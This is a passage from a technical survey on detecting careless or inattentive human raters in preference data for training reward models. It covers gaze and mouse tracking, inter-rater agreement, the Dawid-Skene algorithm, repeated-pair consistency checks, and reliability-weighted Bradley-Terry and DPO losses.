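| All gaze, mouse and length measures | 61% |
| The 50 most useful measures | 64% |
| The same, without gaze | 63% |
| The same, without the mouse | 61% |

The increase from 55% to 64% is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measures from the whole dataset, including the comparisons they later used for testing. The 61% accuracy with all the measures doesn't have this problem and is still better than text alone. Mouse movements were more useful for long responses, which workers had to scroll through, and gaze was more useful for short ones.

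The team also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and a larger model scored their responses from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions from the mouse and length measures raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions more accurate. Training on the workers' own choices raised the score by only 0.11, but this isn't a fair comparison because the training method for the predictions could give more weight to confident ones, and the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence.

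Gaze is hard to interpret even as evidence of preference, because studies disagree about whether people look more at what they prefer. Papadopoulos and colleagues' participants looked longer at the images they chose, and the workers in Chang and colleagues' study tended to read further into the responses they preferred. In the OASST-ETC study, however, people spent more time per word on rejected responses. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. "Rejected" there means that the original dataset ranked the response lower, regardless of the reader's own preference, so those responses may have been harder to read.

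Some reward models use predicted gaze instead of gaze recorded from people. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used a separate model to predict how long people would look at each word, and gave these predictions to the reward model along with the text. On one dataset, this raised a reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to as much as 71.5%. Lee and colleagues spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors, since people take in more than one word at a glance. In their experiments on the same dataset, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8%.

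Synthetic gaze may usefully give a reward model information about reading, but it can't identify inattentive raters. It is calculated from the text alone, so it is the same for a rater who read every word and one who read none.

As with response times, the same gaze data can raise or lower a judgment's weight, depending on whether it is used to predict preferences or to measure attention. If a rater stops reading response B after one sentence and chooses A, a method that predicts preferences would treat the judgment as especially informative, while one that measures attention by the share of words read would give it less weight. A company needs to decide which of the two it wants to measure before it uses gaze to weight judgments.

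### Has anyone used gaze to weight raters?

No published study appears to have used raters' gaze to decide how much their comparisons should count in training a reward model. The closest attempt is a filter that Chang and colleagues applied before their analysis. They set minimums for how much of a worker's gaze fell on the responses and how much of the text the worker viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum. They then read workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or noncommittal. These 24 people had done 9.4% of the tasks.

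The researchers didn't report whether this filter improved the reward model, so the study provides no evidence that gaze-based weighting works. It does suggest that relying on gaze thresholds alone would be risky, because the thresholds flagged almost half of the workers, and more than a third of those flagged kept their place after someone read their summaries.

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a more direct form of weighting, though they haven't tested it. After each choice, participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The total number of switches predicted whether confidence was high with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing that confidence wasn't high. The researchers suggest that reward models could give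 confident judgments more weight, or that companies could filter out uncertain ones or send them for a second review.

A filter with 66% accuracy would make many mistakes. Suppose 450 of 1,000 judgments are highly confident, as in this study, and the filter is equally accurate for confident and uncertain judgments. It would keep about 297 of the confident judgments and 187 of the uncertain ones. The confident share would rise from 45% to 61%, but the company would lose about a third of its confident judgments.

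The more serious problem is that a rater's confidence doesn't show whether they were attentive. A careful rater may feel unsure because the images are equally good, and the method would give their answer less weight because they looked back and forth. A careless rater who glances at one image and presses a key never looks back and forth, so the method would probably treat the answer as highly confident. Response-time methods make the same mistake when they treat an instant click as a strong preference. The model probably had few examples of careless rating to learn from, because the participants worked in a laboratory and spent 11 seconds on each choice.

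Interface logs have come closer to practical use. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) collected behavioral data from Mechanical Turk workers who judged the relevance of search results. It used the data to predict each worker's accuracy and whether each label was correct, then used these predictions when combining the labels. The same approach could work for comparisons if the company had gold questions to train the model on. But judging relevance is different from choosing between two long responses, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur's results suggest that logs are less informative when the work is mostly reading.

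### Consent, missing records and assistive technology

This kind of monitoring can reveal much more than whether someone is reading. Rzeszotarski and Kittur warn that a logging script can send sensitive data without the user noticing. Their own script recorded individual key presses, so they had workers press a button to upload the log when they finished. *Tracing How Annotators Think* notes that behavioral data could reveal who someone is. Papadopoulos and colleagues worry that companies could secretly infer people's preferences from their gaze and use those preferences to manipulate them.

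Mouse tracking is especially easy to misuse because it needs no camera and can run on any website. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, recorded no video and removed workers' identities before releasing the data. But they acknowledge that their results may encourage companies to track users without asking. Someone chatting with a product has less reason to expect tracking than a paid rater who has read a consent form. The rater's consent may still not be entirely free if refusing means losing the job.

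A company can reduce the risk by storing less data. It needs only a few numbers for each comparison to check that a rater opened and scrolled through both responses, and the rater's browser could calculate these without sending the full record of movements.

Monitoring also fails for reasons unrelated to attention. Chang and colleagues required a calibration accuracy of at least 70% to balance data quality against the wide range of cameras people own. A threshold like this can exclude a careful rater with a poor webcam. Across Rzeszotarski and Kittur's three jobs, 28 of 390 submissions (about 7%) arrived without a usable log. Some browsers didn't send one, and extensions that block scripts prevent logging.

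These failures would be especially severe for raters who use assistive technology. A blind rater may listen to the responses through a screen reader, so gaze is irrelevant, and may navigate by keyboard, leaving no mouse movements to record. Showing text only under the cursor could make the job impossible for this rater. Someone who magnifies the screen sees a small part of the page at a time and has to scroll much more than others, which a model could misclassify as indecision or unusually careful reading.

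Papadopoulos and colleagues and the OASST-ETC team studied gaze only in people with normal or corrected vision, so their results can't show how well these measures work for anyone else. A company that uses the measures should at least treat a missing or unusual record as no evidence either way, and offer those raters another way to show attention, such as accessible gold questions.

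## What do agreement and self-consistency reveal about a rater?

A company can also look for inattention in the labels alone. It can measure agreement by comparing a rater's choices with those of other raters, or self-consistency by comparing them with the same rater's earlier choices.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa adjusts the raw agreement between two raters for the matches that luck would produce:

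κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. If both raters choose the left response half the time, they both choose left by chance in 25% of pairs and both choose right in another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Raw agreement of 72%, close to the rate among OpenAI's early raters, then gives

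κ = (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

Perfect agreement gives 1, and two coin-flippers would average 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In this example, alpha is 1 − 0.28/0.50, or 0.44 again. It differs from kappa mainly in that it estimates chance disagreement from all raters' pooled answers. It also works with any number of raters and with missing answers, which suits preference data because most raters see only a small part of a dataset.

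Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on how common each answer is. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of items. If the two answers are equally common, kappa is 0.64. If one answer is right for 95% of items, kappa falls to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate. For this reason, *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter) argues that accurate data doesn't require high chance-corrected agreement. Comparisons between two responses mostly avoid this problem if the company shuffles which response appears on the left, because each side is then the right answer about half the time.

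High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters who make the same mistake still agree. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two raters who always give the wrong answer have perfect chance-corrected agreement.

### From a dataset to a single rater

A group's kappa of 0.44 could come from raters who are all fairly careful, or from a group in which most people read closely and a few guess. To score one rater, a company can average the kappas between that person and each other rater, or count how often the person agrees with the majority.

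When a rater is scored by agreement with the majority, the majority should exclude that rater's own vote. Suppose two careful raters each pick the better response 80% of the time, and a third picks at random without reading. The careful raters agree on 68% of pairs, and the random rater matches them on half of those. On the other 32%, the random rater casts the deciding vote and so always sides with the majority. In total, the random rater agrees with the majority on 66% of pairs.

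A majority vote also counts careless raters as much as careful ones, so it is a poor standard when many raters are careless. Ideally, the company would give careful raters more influence over the estimated answers, but it needs those answers to find out who is careful.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine medical histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients, when nobody knew the true answers. They estimated the true answers and each doctor's error rates together.

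Their algorithm estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true answer. When raters compare two options, A and B, the table has one row for pairs in which A is better and one for pairs in which B is better. A careful rater might choose A 90% of the time in the first row and 15% of the time in the second. A rater who flips a coin chooses A 50% of the time in both.

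The algorithm alternates between two steps. The maximization step takes the current probability that A is better in each pair and uses it to estimate the confusion matrices and the overall share of pairs in which A is better. The expectation step then uses those estimates to update the probability for each pair:

P(A is better | votes) ∝ π_A × θ₁(A, y₁) × θ₂(A, y₂) × …

Here π_A is the share of pairs in which A is better, and θ₁(A, y₁) is the probability that rater 1 gives the answer y₁ when A is better. The algorithm calculates the same product for B and scales the two so that they add up to 1.

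Suppose three raters judge whether A or B is better in each of 12 pairs. Raters 1 and 2 agree on eight pairs. Rater 3 guesses, so matches each of the others half the time. We can start by using the share of votes for A as the probability that A is better.

| Votes of raters 1, 2 and 3 | Number of pairs | Starting probability of A | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 2 | 100% | 93% |
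| A, A, B | 2 | 67% | 77% |
| A, B, A | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| B, A, A | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| A, B, B | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| B, A, B | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| B, B, A | 2 | 33% | 23% |
| B, B, B | 2 | 0% | 7% |

The starting probabilities add up to 6 pairs in which A is better. Rater 1 chose A in 2 + 1.33 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 4.33 of those, or 72%. The table is symmetrical, so rater 1 also chose B in 72% of the pairs in which B is better. Rater 2 also gets 72%, and rater 3 gets 67%.

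For the votes A, A, B, the expectation step gives 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.33 = 0.087 if A is better and 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.67 = 0.026 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.026), or 77%. Rater 3's dissent already counts for less than it did in the starting vote.

Over the next two iterations, rater 3's estimated accuracy falls to 61% and then 57%. It eventually reaches 50%, at which point rater 3's votes have no effect. The algorithm then assigns A a probability of 93% when raters 1 and 2 both choose it, and 50% when they disagree.

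The algorithm's final estimate is 79% accuracy for each of the first two raters, but a perfect rater 1 and a rater 2 who is right two thirds of the time would produce exactly the same table. The two estimates are equal only because the algorithm started with equal votes. Estimating each rater's accuracy requires at least three raters who aren't guessing.

The confusion matrix can also expose some shortcuts, depending on how the company assigns the labels A and B. If A is always the left response, someone who always clicks left has two identical rows, and the algorithm ignores their votes. If A is always the longer response, the same happens to someone who always picks the longer one, as long as the other raters don't share the habit.

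### What the algorithm assumes

The Dawid-Skene algorithm assumes that each item has one true answer. This is reasonable for a patient's medical history, but two careful people can prefer different responses. Researchers who use the algorithm in preference training have to treat one of those preferences as an error.

The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as its key assumption. Under this assumption, one rater wrongly choosing B doesn't make another rater more likely to make the same mistake. A persuasive but false response breaks this assumption because it fools many raters at once.

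*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that the model treats each rater's behavior as constant. If a rater reads closely in the morning and guesses in the afternoon, the model uses a single confusion matrix that doesn't describe the rater's behavior in either period.

Finally, each rater has to judge enough pairs that others also judge. If only one person judges each pair, a company can't measure agreement. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that full confusion matrices often overfit small datasets, and describes a simpler model with a single accuracy for each rater. The median rater in the Community Alignment dataset made 67 comparisons. Even if the company knew all the true answers, its accuracy estimate for someone who got 80% of 67 comparisons right would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

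When its assumptions hold, Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters who made different kinds of errors at different rates, including two who were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Without the two worst raters, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

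### Asking the same rater twice

To test a rater's self-consistency, the company repeats a pair the rater has already judged, hidden among later tasks, and checks whether the rater picks the same response. This test requires neither a true answer nor other raters.

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes this as an alternative to having experts check a sample of each rater's work. In its model, where η is again the share of careful answers and the rest are coin flips, even careful judgments sometimes change, with probability δ/2. The chance that two answers to the same pair match is then

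P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a rater who is careful 95% of the time gives matching answers to 93% of repeated pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so for 86%.

Expert checks are less informative when preferences are divided. If a careful rater and an expert each have a 70% chance of preferring A, they agree only 58% of the time, while a coin-flipper would agree with the expert 50% of the time. On three of four public datasets, the paper estimates that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to be reasonably reliable. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert might have to redo a large part of that work. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs have a clear winner, far fewer checks would be enough.

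The case for self-consistency depends on δ being small. The paper predicts that it is, but uses assumed values of δ to compare self-consistency with expert checks. Evidence from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that δ may not be small. Raters repeated their choice in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one response much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The overall rate of 68% implies a δ of 0.64 if every judgment was careful.

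With δ at 0.64, raters who are careful 95% and 80% of the time would give matching answers 67% and 64% of the time, respectively. I calculate from the formula that telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 3,300 repeated pairs, compared with about 220 if δ were 0.1. The true δ is probably lower than 0.64, because raters could also switch to "about the same", and some may have been careless. But the study had only ten raters, so it can't give a precise value.

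The formula also depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A fully careful rater with a δ of 0.2 and a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs but never changes a careful judgment both match 90% of the time. A low score could therefore mean carelessness or unsettled preferences. The same ambiguity applies to the inconsistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM.

If the company swaps the two sides when it repeats the pair, a rater who always clicks left will choose a different response the second time. Without the swap, this rater would look perfectly consistent.

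The company can also change the wording, for example by asking which response is worse. Someone who didn't read the question may then choose the same response as before. But small changes can alter what a question means, and attentive people respond to them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points when researchers reworded scenarios, while GPT-4 changed its ratings by 0.42. A rater who passes every question to an AI might look more consistent than one who reads the questions.

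Long runs of clicks on the same side are another warning sign, and checking for them requires no extra questions. Some runs will happen by chance, however. If the sides are shuffled, a careful rater will average about one run of ten or more in every 1,000 comparisons, but will have only about a 3% chance of producing a run of 15 or more.

A rater who always picks the longer response passes almost all of these tests. The rater makes the same choice when a pair is repeated or its sides are swapped, and shuffling breaks up any runs. When the question asks for the worse response instead, a rater who notices the change will pick the shorter one, which also looks consistent. One way to catch this habit would be to repeat the pair with enough filler added to the shorter response to make it the longer one, since a careful rater has little reason to switch to it.

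### When raters share an error

Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer response, while the other two read everything and identify the better response 90% of the time. If the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, Dawid-Skene will estimate an accuracy of 100% for the three who don't read and only 58% for the two who do. A company that weighted raters by these estimates would reduce the influence of the two who read the responses.

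*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem among language models. It used Dawid-Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would agree on a false claim, and found that the actual rate could exceed this limit. When several models made the same error, the algorithm counted their agreement as evidence that the false claim was true.

Adding raters doesn't correct errors that most raters share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a shared influence makes voters wrong more often than right. If a shortcut misleads most raters on 10% of pairs, the majority will stay wrong on those pairs however many people vote. Where a shared influence only adds noise, the majority still reaches the right answer but needs more voters to do so.

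### The rater-state hypothesis

Raters could also share a bias because they share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who are under prolonged stress or work with distressing material favor responses that acknowledge emotions immediately, validate the user without conditions and take longer to move on to practical advice.

Raters might label violent or abusive material for a safety project and then judge chatbot responses while still affected by it, or the comparisons themselves might involve distressing subjects, such as self-harm. People who work for the same vendor often have similar quotas, schedules and material, so many of them could shift in the same direction.

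Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to have direct evidence for it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. It makes the hypothesis plausible, but it doesn't show that strain changes people's preferences between chatbot responses, or that raters who compare them work under similar conditions.

The most direct test would be whether raters increasingly prefer validating responses as their exposure to distressing material grows. Only companies and vendors have the records this requires, and the analysis would have to account for changes in the tasks. Outsiders could test whether finished models are unusually validating in conversations about distress but not in neutral ones. But as the paper acknowledges, companies may deliberately train models to be emotionally engaging, so a positive result would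 be weak evidence about raters.

If the hypothesis is right and distressing work shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, measuring agreement could make the problem worse, because a rater whose preferences hadn't shifted would look unreliable. Showing a rater the same pair twice would also miss the shift if both judgments came from the same stressful afternoon. A company could instead repeat pairs before and after a block of distressing work. Many raters changing their answers in the same direction would suggest a shared shift, while changes in both directions would look more like ordinary inconsistency.

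### Telling dissent from carelessness

Agreement scores can be just as unfair to a careful rater with unusual tastes. Suppose one rater prefers short, blunt answers and disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs, and the majority chooses the longer response 60% of the time.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Same choice on a repeated pair | Same choice with sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
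| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left response | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads everything, with settled minority tastes | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The minority rater looks the same as the coin-flipper, and worse than the person who always picks the longer response, if we measure only agreement. Measuring self-consistency as well separates the minority rater from the coin-flipper, but not from the person who picks by length.

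This confusion occurs with real raters too. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that still included the answers of known spammers, and found only two that suited their tests. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of the workers were spammers.

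The researchers scored every rater with three methods and removed the lowest-scoring raters. The first method was average kappa. The second, MACE, is related to Dawid-Skene and assumes that raters either give the true answer or answer from personal habit. The third, CrowdTruth, measures agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.

On the crowdworker survey, none of the methods classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE did better only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they worked best at 2–4%. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

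The attempts to detect spammers failed partly because they assumed that spammers answer at random. Most spammers' answer patterns resembled everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. A rater who always gives the most popular answer can agree with others quite often. Shuffling which response appears on each side removes this advantage for raters who always click left, but not for raters who follow a popular shortcut such as choosing the longer response.

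Neither dataset contained comparisons of chatbot responses, and the earlier checks may have mislabeled some people as spammers. Even so, the results are a good reason not to remove many raters based on agreement alone.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that gives each item a separate true answer for each group of raters, such as an age group, rather than assuming one true answer for everyone. The model estimates how often each rater departs from their own group's answer. In simulations where a fifth of the raters belonged to a minority group, its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

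The method needs enough raters from each group. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy, but at 10% the method would have needed more than 15. On real data, models trained on the method's output predicted different groups' politeness ratings better, but their predictions of offensiveness ratings did not improve significantly. Demographic groups may not match the way people's tastes differ, and the method still treats someone who disagrees with their own group as careless.

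*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how much they agree with each other, so it doesn't need their personal details. But raters who use the same shortcut, such as picking the longer response, also agree with each other very closely. A method like this could put them in one group and preserve their habit as a perspective.

A company can also check whether a rater's disagreements follow a stable pattern. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had each participant rate 30 emotional scenarios, then split each person's scenarios in half and compared how that person departed from the average in each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.659, and shuffling the participants' identities removed it. Random clicking can't produce such a stable pattern, but a rater who uses a shortcut can, so the company would also need to check whether length or screen position explains the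 disagreements.

Pairs on which almost everyone agrees may be more useful. In the example, the minority rater agrees with the majority on all the undisputed pairs, while the coin-flipper agrees on only half. If the company chooses undisputed pairs in which the shorter response wins, the rater who always picks the longer response gets them all wrong. These pairs work much like gold questions, and they fail in the same way if most of the raters who set the consensus weren't reading.

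## How is evidence of attention turned into a training weight?

A company with evidence about its raters' attention can use it to remove a rater, remove individual judgments, multiply the loss for a judgment by a weight, or build inattention into the formula that links reward scores to choices.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes removing inattentive raters, along with everything they did, when the raters are chatbot users choosing between two responses. The company can't plant gold questions among requests that users write themselves, so two models of different strength write the responses. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random, who choose it half the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices, and only users above a threshold contribute to training. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude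 a user at 0.49 and keep one at 0.51, although no realistic amount of data could tell them apart.

Removing individual judgments suits raters who read closely only some of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filtered its data this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that one rater's labels can shift with the conditions of the work, which is another reason to filter by judgment.

A loss weight keeps a rater's judgment but reduces its influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score that combines several tests of self-consistency. They list an average and a minimum as ways to combine the tests, and the two can give very different scores. A rater who always clicks left might score 1 on three tests and 0 on the one that swaps the left and right responses, which gives an average of 0.75 but a minimum of 0.

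Weights can also apply to pairs. When raters split on a pair, Huang and colleagues add up the estimated reliability of the raters on each side and shrink the pair's DPO loss as the two totals get closer. This limits the damage from careless votes, but it also shrinks the loss for pairs on which attentive raters disagree.

### The effect of a fixed loss weight

Suppose a company has 100 labels for one pair. Attentive raters gave 70 of them and chose A 80% of the time, and the other 30 are random. A then has 56 + 15 = 71 votes. If the company gives the random labels a weight of 0.2, A's share becomes

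(56 + 0.2 × 15) / (70 + 0.2 × 30) = 59/76 = 78%,

which is much closer to the true value of 80%.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. Survey statisticians measure this loss with Kish's formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 70 labels with weight 1 and 30 with weight 0.2, it gives 76² / (70 + 30 × 0.04), or about 81 labels.

| Weight of the random labels | Fitted share for A | Effective sample size |
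|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 81 |
| 0 | 80% | 70 |

Kish's formula depends only on the weights, not on whether the labels contain any information. The random labels contain none, so a company that knew which ones they were should remove them. A weight of 0.2 makes more sense when the company only suspects that those 30 labels are random, because some of them may come from raters who did read.

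Loss weights only change how much some labels count relative to others. Suppose raters prefer response A 80% of the time when they read the pair, but every rater reads only 60% of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. A then wins 68% of the votes, and multiplying every loss by 0.6 leaves that share unchanged. Recovering the 80% requires a model of how the careless labels arise. If half the guesses go to A, guessing contributes 20 percentage points to its share. Attentive judgments contribute the other 48, and dividing 48 by the 60% of pairs that were read gives 80%.

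The company can correct this bias if it knows the overall rate of guessing, even if it doesn't know which labels are random. In the example with 100 labels, it could subtract the 15 votes that A should get from guessing and divide the remaining 56 by 70. Evidence about individual labels makes the estimate more precise. The standard error would be about 6 points with this correction, compared with 5 if the company could identify and remove the random labels.

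### Three models of an unreliable rater

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an attentive rater chooses A with probability p = σ(r_A − r_B). Researchers have extended the model to unreliable raters in three main ways.

The coin-flip model assumes that a rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise guesses:

P(rater chooses A) = q·p + (1 − q)/2

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use this version to rank generative AI models from human votes.

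Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, assumes that an unreliable rater sometimes reports the opposite of the true preference:

P(rater chooses A) = β·p + (1 − β)(1 − p)

Here β is the probability that the rater reports the true preference. If β is 0.5, the formula always gives one half, so the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. If β is below 0.5, the model reverses the rater's labels. This is useful if the rater misread the instructions and kept choosing the worse response, but it is unfair to a careful rater with unusual tastes, whose votes for short responses could count as votes for long ones.

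The coin-flip model and Crowd-BT are the same formula when β = (1 + q)/2. A rater who guesses on 40% of pairs reports the wrong preference on 20% of them, so a q of 0.6 corresponds to a β of 0.8. The only difference is that Crowd-BT also allows for raters who do worse than chance.

The temperature model multiplies the reward gap by a number θ for each rater:

P(rater chooses A) = σ(θ(r_A − r_B))

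In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let θ range from 1 for an ideal rater to −1 for one who reverses every preference, with 0 for a random rater. Liu and colleagues used the same formula for effort in their analysis of bonuses.

The temperature model differs from the others on easy pairs. The table compares three raters, with q, β and θ set so that both unreliable raters choose A 68% of the time when an attentive rater would choose it 80% of the time.

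| Reward gap | Attentive rater | Coin-flip (q = 0.6) or Crowd-BT (β = 0.8) | Temperature (θ = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 90% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 96% |

Someone who hasn't read the responses is as likely to miss an obvious difference as a subtle one, so the coin-flip model describes inattention better. The temperature model suits a rater who reads but judges roughly, because of haste or lack of skill. A company could use gold questions of varying difficulty to see which model fits. A rater who still makes mistakes on the easiest questions probably isn't reading.

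None of these models describes a rater who takes a shortcut. The FactorBT model from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) comes closer. As Shejole and colleagues describe it, FactorBT replaces the coin flip with a choice that depends on irrelevant features such as screen position. In simplified form,

P(rater chooses A) = q·p + (1 − q)·s,

where s is the probability that the shortcut picks A. Suppose 40% of labels always go to the longer response, and B is longer. A then wins only 48% of the votes, as in the earlier example. With s at 0, the model solves 0.6 × p = 0.48 and recovers the true 80%. The coin-flip model would estimate p at (0.48 − 0.20)/0.6 = 47% and rank B first.

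However, a company using FactorBT has to list the possible shortcuts in advance. Screen position is a safe choice because it should never matter. Length is harder, since a rater may prefer a longer response after careful thought, and the model could wrongly treat that preference as a shortcut.

### How the coin-flip model weights a label

The weight follows from the gradient, which determines how far each label moves the scores in training. Let d be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The log-likelihood of the label is

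log(q·σ(d) + (1 − q)/2).

The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of the log-likelihood is

q·σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / (q·σ(d) + (1 − q)/2) = γ × (1 − σ(d)),

where

γ = q·σ(d) / (q·σ(d) + (1 − q)/2).

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient. By Bayes' rule, γ is the probability that the rater was attentive, given the label they chose. Training with the coin-flip model is therefore ordinary Bradley-Terry training with each label weighted by γ, except that γ changes as the scores change. Aczel and colleagues alternate between calculating γ for every label and using those values to update the scores and each rater's q. The Dawid-Skene algorithm similarly alternates between estimating answers and estimating error rates.

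Suppose the probability that a rater is paying attention, q, is 0.6, and an inattentive rater picks A or B at random. Each option then has a 0.20 chance of being picked by a guess. If the model gives A an 80% chance, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20) = 0.71. A vote for B gets only 0.12/(0.12 + 0.20) = 0.38, because a surprising label is more likely to be a guess.

| Label | Bradley-Terry gradient | Weight γ | Coin-flip gradient |
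|---|---|---|---|
| A, as expected | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| B, a surprise | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The surprising label still moves the scores about twice as much as the expected one, instead of four times as much. This reduces the outsized effect of a careless click on an easy pair.

### When the reward model is wrong

The formula for γ treats the reward model's current scores as correct, so it can discount the labels that would correct the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, but most attentive raters prefer B. With q at 0.6, each vote for B gets a weight of only 0.13, and that weight approaches zero as the model becomes more confident in A.

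The danger is greatest when the model has learned its scores from little data, because γ does not account for their uncertainty. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, every label gets a weight of q. The problem begins once the model has learned from a few labels and gives less weight to others that contradict them.

The temperature model is safer in this respect because its gradient, θ(1 − σ(θd)), never falls below θ/2 for a surprising label. In the example with a 95% prediction, a vote for B from a rater with θ = 0.54 would produce a gradient of 0.45, compared with 0.12 under the coin-flip model. However, a careless click on an easy pair also does more damage under the temperature model.

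*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) relies even more on the model's own predictions. It uses Crowd-BT's formula but gives each comparison, rather than each rater, its own reliability weight. A penalty keeps this weight at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough, in which case the weight falls. At a weight of 0, the method treats the label as reversed.

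When each comparison has only one label, the method can only check that label against the model's prediction. Luo and colleagues therefore train the model with ordinary DPO before adjusting any weights, a precaution that also makes sense for the coin-flip model. When they randomly reversed 10–30% of a language model's training labels, the method down-weighted about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the correct ones, so at least half of the labels it down-weighted were correct.

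A better reward model would help only up to a point. Luo and colleagues prove that, if reversed and correct labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true reward gap would have a 1/(1 + e^|gap|) chance of misjudging whether a single label was reversed. For a pair on which attentive raters split 80 to 20, that is a 20% error rate. Lowering it requires more labels or evidence from outside the labels.

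### Separating reward scale from reliability

Labels alone also can't show how reliable raters are in absolute terms, because the probabilities in the temperature model depend only on the product θ(r_A − r_B). If we double every reward and halve every θ, the predictions stay the same. We therefore can't distinguish reliable raters with weak preferences from unreliable raters with strong ones.

The solution is to fix the scale by convention. Shejole and colleagues center the rewards on zero, rescale them to a root mean square of 1, and adjust every θ to compensate. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) likewise normalizes the scores from this kind of model because their scale is arbitrary. A company could instead set the average θ to 1. In each case, the data still show which raters are more reliable. For reinforcement learning, the developer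 must then set the penalty for drift to suit the chosen scale.

The coin-flip model has a similar problem. In an example from Cai and Li, a user picks one model's responses 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive and prefer that model 60% of the time, or may always prefer it but pay attention only 20% of the time, which also gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60%. To tell these cases apart, they suggest using outside knowledge, such as an upper limit on how often people could prefer the stronger model, or an estimate of that rate from a few tens of expert labels.

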